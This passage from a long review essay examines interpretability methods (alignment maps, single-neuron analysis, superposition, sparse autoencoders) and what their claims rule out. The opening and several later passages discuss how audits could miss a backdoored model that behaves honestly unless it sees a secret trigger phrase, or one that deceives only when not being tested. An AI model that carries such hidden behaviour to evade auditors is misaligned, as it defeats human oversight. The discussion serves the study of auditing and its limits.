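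Parasites could cause a false alarm in a safety audit. Suppose one direction in a model separates test prompts from real users' requests, and another makes its answers more deceptive. A linear map might combine the two directions, so that swaps appear to show that the model deceives people when nobody is testing it, even if the model itself never connects the two.

A flexible map could also lead an auditor to clear a dangerous model. Suppose a model answers honestly unless it sees a secret phrase, and none of the auditor's inputs contain that phrase. On those inputs, the model gives the same answers as an algorithm that is always honest. By the theorem, some map will match the model to the honest algorithm, so a perfect score would add no evidence beyond the model's good behavior during the test. Using only rotations would make a match more informative, but failing to match a dangerous algorithm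 would not show that the model lacks it. For example, a search using only rotations found no carry variable in a model that adds almost perfectly, but the model may still have one.

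## Single neurons: from one concept to a few computational roles

If every neuron had its own meaning, researchers could interpret a network without probes or alignment maps, because the network's design already fixes what its neurons are. But researchers still decide how to label each neuron and how much of its activity the label has to account for, and these two decisions largely determine what a claim about neurons rules out.

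### Cat faces and car fronts

Early studies of image-recognition networks found neurons that seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle. *Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) described an exception in the image network InceptionV1, a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The article called such neurons polysemantic. It also showed a car detector that appeared to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons, and suggested that the network was storing information about cars in those neurons for later ones to recover.

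This neuron was a counterexample to strict monosemanticity, and other work questioned whether neurons were good units of analysis. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared the neurons of AlexNet, another image network, with its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. The most important components gave a more complete account of the network than the most important neurons did, and people in a user study found them easier to interpret. Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons looked about as meaningful as single neurons. If so, finding a meaning for a neuron is not evidence that neurons are better units than other combinations.

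### Superposition in a toy model

Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, proposed a reason why networks would mix unrelated concepts. They trained a tiny network to compress *m* features into a smaller number *n* of dimensions and then rebuild them:

$$h = Wx,\qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{\top}h+b\big)$$

Here *x* lists the strengths of the features, *h* is the compressed version, *x*′ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared difference between *x* and *x*′, with errors on more important features counting more.

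Suppose the network has to store two equally important features in one number. It can set *h* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> and read the first feature from positive values and the second from negative ones. The reconstruction is perfect when only one feature is active. If both are active, with strengths 0.8 and 0.3, *h* is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0, so each output is wrong by 0.3, the smaller strength.

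The benefit of sharing depends on sparsity, or how rarely features are active. If each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other and with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared error is *p*²/3. A network that stores only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second has an expected error of *p*/3. Sharing therefore makes the error 20 times smaller when features are active 5% of the time, but doesn't reduce it when both are always active. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments with five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when all were always active. When each was inactive 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

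The compressed list *h* has no activation function, so this is a model of storage, and its dimensions are not quite neurons. A variant that also applied ReLU to *h* developed polysemantic neurons as features became sparser. Under superposition, each concept still has a direction, but that direction need not be a single neuron. Superposition also implies that which concepts share a neuron is close to arbitrary.

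Measurements from 2023 seemed to confirm that single neurons were poor units to interpret. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer language model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. At OpenAI, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and then predict their activations from the descriptions. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the descriptions captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Many researchers turned to learned dictionaries instead. But a low score in the GPT-4 test can mean either that a neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find one.

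### Small circuits made of neurons

In a language model, neurons belong to blocks called MLPs. Each MLP reads from the residual stream, a running total that carries information through the layers, and adds its own output to it. In recent models such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, that output is

$$\sum_i a_i\,w_i,\qquad a_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i)\,u_i$$

where *g<sub>i</sub>* and *u<sub>i</sub>* are two weighted sums of the input. SiLU is close to zero when *g<sub>i</sub>* is very negative and close to *g<sub>i</sub>* when it is large, so *g<sub>i</sub>* works as a gate. The neuron's activation is *a<sub>i</sub>*, which can be positive or negative, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed vector that the activation multiplies.

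*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons because they used the coordinates of the summed output instead of the individual activations *a<sub>i</sub>*. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching to the activations alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and sparse autoencoders.

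The task was subject-verb agreement, for example whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents". The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the most influential neurons as the circuit. On 40 other pairs, they tested whether the difference in probability remains when every neuron outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, and whether it disappears when only the circuit's neurons are fixed. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

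These results show that the model doesn't spread verb agreement evenly over most of its neurons. They don't establish that each of the 200 neurons has one meaning, since a neuron could help with verb agreement in these sentences and do something unrelated in other text, such as a recipe.

### Reinterpreting the early evidence

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had worked on *Zoom In* and started the OpenAI project on GPT-2 neurons, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the original evidence. He writes that no later neuron uses the supposedly hidden combination of dog neurons to detect a car. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which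 does not contain "iy".

*AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (DeepTech深科技, 2026) describes how Cammarata reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of sharp V shapes that open outwards. Fox faces and some flames and jets of water also excite it, while rounded shapes suppress it. Like the switch to "mine" and "yours" in Othello, this redefines the feature after a failure. The new definition does rule something out, because a strong response to round objects would contradict it, as would no response to a plain V without a cat or car.

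Cammarata's experiments on network size are a better test, because the two accounts predict different results. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in a smaller network should each respond to more unrelated things. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. Neurons that had each detected curves at one angle were replaced by neurons for broader patterns, such as continuous curves and closed loops, not by random mixtures. He also trained a network with a modern design, on the same data and at a similar size, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This counts against the view that the original network's neurons were hard to interpret because there were too few of them, although others could dispute which neurons are "easy to interpret".

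For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Critics thought the conclusions went too far. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' internal processes. Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate measure different things, because knowing what every neuron responds to would not explain how the neurons produce an answer together.

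Researchers also still disagree about superposition in neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still describes neurons as polysemantic, each contributing to several features in ways that depend on context. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The residual stream also has more need for compression, since it has fewer dimensions than each MLP has neurons (4,096 versus 14,336 in Llama 3.1 8B). This view fits the original toy model, whose compressed list resembles a residual stream more than a layer of neurons. If Linsefors is right, the argument for superposition could be sound and still imply little about neurons.

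### From one concept to a few modes

Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, published a more technical account in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts, while the others stay idle.

They first measured how much of the neurons' activity the model needs. In each run, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. If the loss had started at 2 on the usual logarithmic scale, a 2.9% rise would lower the probability of the correct token by about 6% on a typical prediction. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Earlier research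 on image models had found instead that the highest activations account for only a small part of a neuron's effect.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons caused each strong activation and which later ones used it, and grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the causal effect. They accept that "some neurons are genuinely polysemantic" and claim only that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions. Unlike "each neuron responds to one concept", this claim is not universal, describes functions instead of concepts, and excludes most activations. But it makes numerical predictions about new text, which the original claim did not.

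Their analysis includes random-direction baselines, which replace a single neuron with a random combination of neurons. This comparison is essential given what Szegedy and colleagues reported, because a small number of modes supports the claim about neurons only to the extent that random directions have more.

### Judging a neuron by its output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic asked what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention "John", but it has a single role when judged by its output.

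Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Part of this consistency follows from the equation for an MLP. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector *w<sub>i</sub>*, so its contribution can change only in size and sign across contexts, even if the weights are random. The equation does not guarantee the empirical finding that this vector usually corresponds to one concept, since a vector could promote "John" and "carburettor" together.

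Counting a neuron's jobs by its outputs also allows more varied behavior to qualify as one job. A neuron that promotes the word "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money has one job if the analyst counts words, but two if the analyst counts meanings. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know why the model said "bank".

### What "one job" rules out

Any two things have something in common. Tigges and colleagues cite the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, who pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers share endlessly many properties, because both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001 kilograms, and so on. An analyst who describes a neuron's role only after seeing what activates it can therefore always find a single role that fits.

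Recursive generalization has the same weakness if any chain of associations is allowed. The responses of a neuron for cats and cars could have spread from "cat" to "jaguar" to "Jaguar" to "car". But the hypothesis also implies that the neuron should have responded to the intermediate steps before the last one, and researchers can check this on copies of the network saved during training. A neuron that acquired two responses with no link between them at any stage would count against the hypothesis. Cammarata reports that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked.

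Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two, and on how many weak activations the analyst includes. Weak activations tend to add related material, as when a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If he considers only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons he has examined closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though these samples are small. He does not want to standardise the cut-off across neurons, and thinks the exact score matters much less than why things share a neuron.

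That priority is reasonable, but "not arbitrary" also needs a test that could fail. A researcher could show raters pairs of text groups, some in which both groups excite the same neuron and some in which they excite different neurons, without saying which is which. If raters judged the groups to be related equally often in both kinds of pair, the label "one job" would rule out nothing.

Tigges and colleagues agree that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on the choice of concept. They therefore define a neuron's roles by its connections, and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as a secondary question. The number of roles then depends less on an analyst's vocabulary, but it still depends on how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same role. A looser rule will produce fewer roles for any network, so the number is informative only if the researchers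 fix the rule in advance and also apply it to random directions.

### Predictions that can fail

A plausible label is, by itself, weak evidence of what a neuron does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Similarly, an AI agent that tries many descriptions of a neuron and keeps the best one may end up with a description that fits only by chance. Testing the chosen description on new text reduces this risk.

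The Goodfire researchers made four such tests. In the first three, a model received only the written description of a neuron:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages in which the neuron fires from random text | 95% correct |
| Predict the neuron's strong activations token by token, to replace the deleted originals | Undid 73% of the damage that could be undone |
| Write text that excites the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |
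| Write text that should excite the neuron, and similar text that should not (200 random neurons) | 76% of the first kind caused strong activation, and 11% of the second |

Random text is an easy comparison, which makes the 95% figure less impressive. A judge only has to notice references to Colorado to recognise the passages that excite a Colorado neuron. Accuracy on a balanced test also overstates how useful a description is for rare events. If a neuron fires in 1 passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time whether or not it fires, the judge will raise about 50 false alarms for each passage where the neuron fires.

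The fourth test, which DeepTech深科技 describes, is harder because the negative examples resemble the positive ones. The two success rates, 76% and 89%, average 82.5%. But the results cover only descriptions the researchers could evaluate, and neurons whose descriptions nobody can evaluate may be among the harder cases.

Writing text to match a neuron's description tests whether the described content is enough to make the neuron fire, but it doesn't show what else does. Tigges and colleagues report a neuron that fires mostly for Colorado but in rare cases for tornadoes, and a description that mentioned only Colorado could pass this test perfectly. To find omissions, researchers have to start from texts in which the neuron fires and check how many the description accounts for. The replacement test measures whether a description captures the part of a neuron's behaviour that affects the output,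 so a description of irrelevant activity would fail it.

### The choice of texts and models

A neuron can look simple on one set of texts and complicated on another. In 2021 Bolukbasi and colleagues found that descriptions of neurons in BERT, an early language model, changed with the dataset. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises this objection to the Goodfire results. A theory of a model's neurons is most useful if it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where surprises are also likely. testingthewaters asks for tests on patterns the model must learn within the prompt, on gibberish, on strings known to cause odd behaviour, on system prompts and other documents emphasised in late training, and on malicious prompts.

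The router in a mixture-of-experts model also selects texts. inneratom-ai (2026) noticed in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that neurons in the experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity may come from sorting the inputs. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on which token it receives.

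inneratom-ai also repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original figure of 7.8% also left out an expert that processes every token. Once that expert is included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all the neurons compete in one ranking. "Sparse" can therefore be true of the share even when there are far too many active neurons for a person to read.

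### Refuting the 2026 version, and the problem of weak activations

The claim that most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a few describable functions would fail if random directions in the same layers had as few modes and equally predictive descriptions. It would also fail as a general claim about the model if descriptions written from ordinary text could not predict strong activations in the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. The claim that weak activations matter little would fail if removing them destroyed a particular ability, even if average loss rose only slightly. These claims concern most neurons, so one polysemantic neuron would not refute them, and a critic has to examine a random sample.

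Average loss barely reflects rare behaviour. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in response to a trigger that affects 1 token in 100,000, and that this behaviour depends on weak activations. Removing them might raise the loss on each of those tokens by 10, which would make the dangerous output about 22,000 times less likely. If the average loss is 2, it would rise by only 0.005%. A researcher who allows a rise of 2.9% could therefore delete these activations and conclude that they were unimportant.

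An agent that reads only strong activations can also miss a rare role. If the trigger causes one in every 1,000 of a neuron's strong activations, an agent that reads 100 of them at random has about a 10% chance of seeing one caused by the trigger. If it sees none, its description would leave out the role an auditor most needs to know about, but could still predict the neuron's activations on ordinary text very well.

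In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons can help an auditor detect hidden behaviour in models that researchers had deliberately altered. To rule such behaviour out, an auditor would also have to account for the weak activations that neuron descriptions leave out. An auditor who can already trigger a behaviour can remove these activations and see whether the behaviour changes, but has no prompt on which to run this check for an unknown behaviour.

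## Sparse autoencoders: from the model's true features to useful ones

A network's design fixes what its neurons are, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own units. Researchers first applied SAEs to language models hoping that the learned units would be the ones the model computes with. Many now claim only that the units are useful, and how much this claim rules out depends on what the units are supposed to be useful for.

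### What the training rewards

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of strengths *z*, one for each latent. The decoder gives each latent a fixed vector *d<sub>j</sub>* and adds these vectors in proportion to their strengths:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_j z_j\,d_j+b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

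$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j|\Big]$$

The first term penalises differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. A newer design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the *k* strongest latents for each input. A dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many latents as the activation has numbers, so many combinations of latents could reproduce the same activation, and sparsity selects among them.

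The loss does not reward latents for being meaningful or for being used by later layers, so Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) could use the model's output as independent evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and found a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Deleting the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters.

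They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", but took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are just a convenient description. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the strong reading a testable definition. Units are canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). This rules out two equally good dictionaries with different latents, a dictionary that leaves something out, and a latent made of meaningful parts.

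### Splitting, and the choice of dictionary size

Base64 is a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for it in a dictionary of 512. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode ordinary text. Their dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues called this feature splitting, and suggested that a small dictionary summarises the true features while a larger one separates them.

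Splitting is compatible with the strong reading if it eventually stops. Bricken and colleagues noted that it might not stop if some features are curved shapes, like the circle of weekdays. No finite set of directions describes such a shape uniquely, and each larger dictionary could divide the curve more finely.

Leask and colleagues tested what a larger dictionary adds. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some latents reduced the reconstruction error, so they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others increased the error because they duplicated what the smaller dictionary already contained.

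Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that they were combinations of simpler features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination and use only the "blue square" latent, so the sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations over the six basic features. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first one's decoder vectors, it split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

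The second SAE has its own size and sparsity setting, so its parts need not be atomic either. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that an SAE can miss a feature even when the model stores it as a direction. Suppose one feature is "starts with S" and another is the word "short", which never occurs without the first. A dictionary with one latent for each feature has to activate both latents on "short". But if the "short" latent's vector also includes the "starts with S" direction, the SAE can reconstruct that word's activation perfectly without activating the "starts with S" latent.

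If both features are present with probability *q*, only the general one is present with probability *p*, and each has strength 1, absorption reduces the expected sparsity penalty, before multiplying by λ, from *p* + 2*q* to *p* + *q*. In Chanin and colleagues' toy model, the general feature is present 25% of the time and the specific one 5%, so *p* is 0.20 and *q* is 0.05. Absorption therefore reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy. The SAE recovered the toy features perfectly when they all occurred independently, but absorbed the general feature when one depended on another, as the calculation predicts.

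They found the same pattern in public SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it did not fire on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's vector pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but the latent fired about five times as strongly as the main latent normally did, which compensated for the weak alignment. Deleting the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". Deleting it had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from its vector.

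Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it, so making a dictionary larger does not solve the problem. None of the Gemma dictionaries identified first letters as well as a linear probe did. A researcher who reads only the texts on which a latent fires will not notice the texts on which it should have fired but didn't. This is a serious weakness if the latent is supposed to track deception.

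### Different seeds and unexplained error

If the latents were unique, two SAEs with the same size and training data should learn the same ones, even if they start from different random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose which found that such SAEs learn different features. Measuring the overlap between two SAEs requires a rule for pairing their latents. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses an algorithm that finds the best overall matching based on how similar the latents' vectors are.

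Bricken and colleagues had made a related comparison between two language models trained with different random seeds. The median latent from one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match from the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that many latents recur across training runs. But the comparison favors latents, because each latent had 4,096 candidates for a match and each neuron only 512. A latent with no counterpart may still be real, since the other dictionary could have split the same concept differently.

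Completeness fails if the reconstruction leaves out something the model uses. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with reconstructions from their main dictionary, the model kept 79% of the layer's contribution to its predictions. Their largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. Some of the remaining error may come from missing latents that a larger dictionary would include. But Chanin and colleagues cite Engels and colleagues as finding that some SAE error is not linearly decomposable. If so, adding more directions will not remove all of the error.

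### Dictionaries tested on known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random vectors in 100 dimensions and added about 20 of them together to make each example. They trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

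When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true features, even when true features exist.

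*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar failure with 256 features in 64 dimensions. Theory suggested that the SAEs would either recover the features or merge related ones, but the trained SAEs did neither. Proofs about the best possible dictionary, including proofs that it merges features, may not describe the dictionary that training produces.

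These experiments and the absorption result count against the claim that SAEs find a model's features, but not against the claim that the model has them.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Researchers often score latents the same way they score neurons, by testing how well a language model's description of each one predicts where it fires. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to SAEs for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with versions with random weights, including one that kept the average and spread of the trained weights in each matrix.

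The scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model but were further apart in small models. As a further control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to about chance.

The control suggests that random networks score so well because they treat each occurrence of a word in a similar way. An SAE can then find a latent for that word, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks the spread increased in later layers, while in random ones most latents kept responding to one or a few tokens. The usual score did not measure this difference between the dictionaries.

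In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and found that the resulting dictionary had many single-word latents. They could not make much sense of the others. The Heap result therefore shows that an average description score is weak evidence of what training added, not that training adds nothing.

### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE instead. They built three baselines:

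- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' vectors are random and never change, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the vectors can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the directions that determine when each latent fires are random, while the firing thresholds and the decoder are trained.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test scores descriptions of latents, as above. Sparse probing asks how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as the topic of a news story. Causal editing transfers latents between inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. With 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 160 of them active at a time, one SAE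 design gave these results:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In Korznikov and colleagues' headline results, the best baseline for each test scores 0.87 against the trained SAE's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on all three tests. Across two models, three layers and two designs, the trained SAE was better by a statistically significant margin in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

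The "random" baselines also contain some learned information. If a vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point, 36% of its squared length can come from training. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that share to about 10%, the causal editing score fell only to 0.68. The vectors of the frozen decoder in the table were drawn to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations, so they too contained some information about the model.

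Random guessing scores 0.50 on probing, so the frozen decoder achieves about 87% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. With so many latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The editing score has a similar weakness. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen dictionary explained no variance and did no better than guessing on probing, but it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The editing score averages success at changing one fact with success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing can probably score about half the maximum.

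The comparison shows that good results on these tests do not establish that an SAE has found the model's own units. It does not show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) supports that criticism. It scored SAEs repeatedly during training and found that some standard measures got worse.

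### Explanations as statistical estimates

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues argue that comparing results with random networks is only a first step. They want researchers to treat an explanation as an estimate and to specify three things: the questions it should answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. If *q* is a question about the network and *e* is an explanation, the quantity to minimise is

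$$L(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to }q,\ \text{answer predicted by }e)\big]$$

where *D* measures the error. For an SAE, the questions could be what the activation is on each input, the possible explanations could be all dictionaries of a certain size and sparsity, and *D* could be squared distance. The lowest achievable error shows whether any explanation of this kind fits well.

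Méloux and colleagues call the task identifiable if only one explanation achieves that minimum. If several do, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, and the researcher should report the whole set. Dictionaries trained from different seeds may belong to such a set. Researchers can shrink the set by considering fewer kinds of explanation or by asking more discriminating questions, for example about the effects of interventions. Dropping the questions that an explanation fails to answer lets more explanations fit.

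They also recommend reporting uncertainty and using several null models. Randomizing the weights of one block tests whether a result depends on that block, and using a partly trained network tests whether it depends on later training. Someone who believes that a model has true features can accept all this, since identifying them requires evidence that singles out one set of features.

The framework doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a task that favours their preferred explanation. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers only to disclose the choice, and they exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

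### Measures that detect training

Some newer measures do separate trained dictionaries from untrained ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used photographs of birds and everyday scenes to match latents in image-model SAEs to human labels such as "striped belly". They then edited images to change one labelled property at a time and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off as they should. Trained SAEs passed much more often than an untrained SAE, which scored close to zero.

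An untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than those of Korznikov and colleagues, in which one part is still trained. Klotz and colleagues' trained SAEs also matched the human labels much worse than linear probes did. Larger dictionaries often matched the labels better but responded worse to edited images, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs for a small language model and for a copy with random weights. It measures how unevenly the latents' vectors share the available dimensions. This unevenness was higher for the trained model in all ten layers tested, while for the random copy it stayed within 1% of its theoretical minimum. This is good evidence that the dictionary reflects something the model learned, though it comes from one pair of models and doesn't show whether any latent has the meaning a researcher gives it.

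### Discovering concepts and acting on them

SAEs may be better at revealing unknown concepts than at detecting or controlling known ones. Researchers who know which concept they want can label examples and train a probe, and probes did better than SAE latents in tests by Chanin and colleagues and by Klotz and colleagues. Without a concept in mind, researchers have nothing to label, but an SAE can still suggest candidates. For example, Bricken and colleagues investigated a latent whose behaviour puzzled them and found that their model distinguished base64 strings that encode ordinary text from other base64 strings, which they had not expected.

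A dictionary does not have to be unique or complete to help researchers discover concepts. Two dictionaries with different latents may both suggest real concepts, and absorption matters less if the researcher uses a latent only as a clue and then builds a separate detector. But the researcher still has to test the concept on new examples, because a dictionary trained on a network with random weights also produces latents with plausible descriptions.

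Researchers who want to use a latent directly need it to respond reliably. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether latents in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stayed active when a text was paraphrased. For rare latents, the average probability of staying active fell from 0.645 with 32 latents allowed per token to 0.497 with 128, although reconstruction improved. Many of these latents were close to the cut-off, so a small change in wording let others displace them. A different training method raised the probability by about 9 percentage points on new texts. Some rare latents may respond to wording instead of meaning, and those should switch off when the wording changes.

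### What "useful" rules out

The claim that SAEs are useful rules out almost nothing, because a dictionary that fails at one task may help with another. It becomes testable when researchers name the model, the task and the alternative to compare against. For detection, they could claim that a latent identifies a concept in new texts, including paraphrases, better than the best latent from a frozen dictionary. Equal performance would refute this. If they also claim that an SAE is the best tool for detection, it has to beat a linear probe trained on the same labels.

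Testing the claim that training makes dictionaries useful for discovery requires a different comparison. Researchers could give one team a trained dictionary, another a soft-frozen one and a third the model's neurons, and allow each the same time to propose concepts. They would then test every proposal on new examples and with new interventions. The claim would fail if the team with the soft-frozen dictionary found as many concepts that passed as the team with the trained one.

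## Circuits: from separate modules to overlapping parts

To explain how a network produces an answer, researchers need to know which units work together as well as what each one responds to. The simplest hypothesis is strict modularity, in which the network divides into separate parts that each do one job. Researchers have weakened this claim twice, first by proposing that each task has its own small circuit, and later by proposing that these circuits overlap and partly duplicate one another.

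### Modularity in the weights

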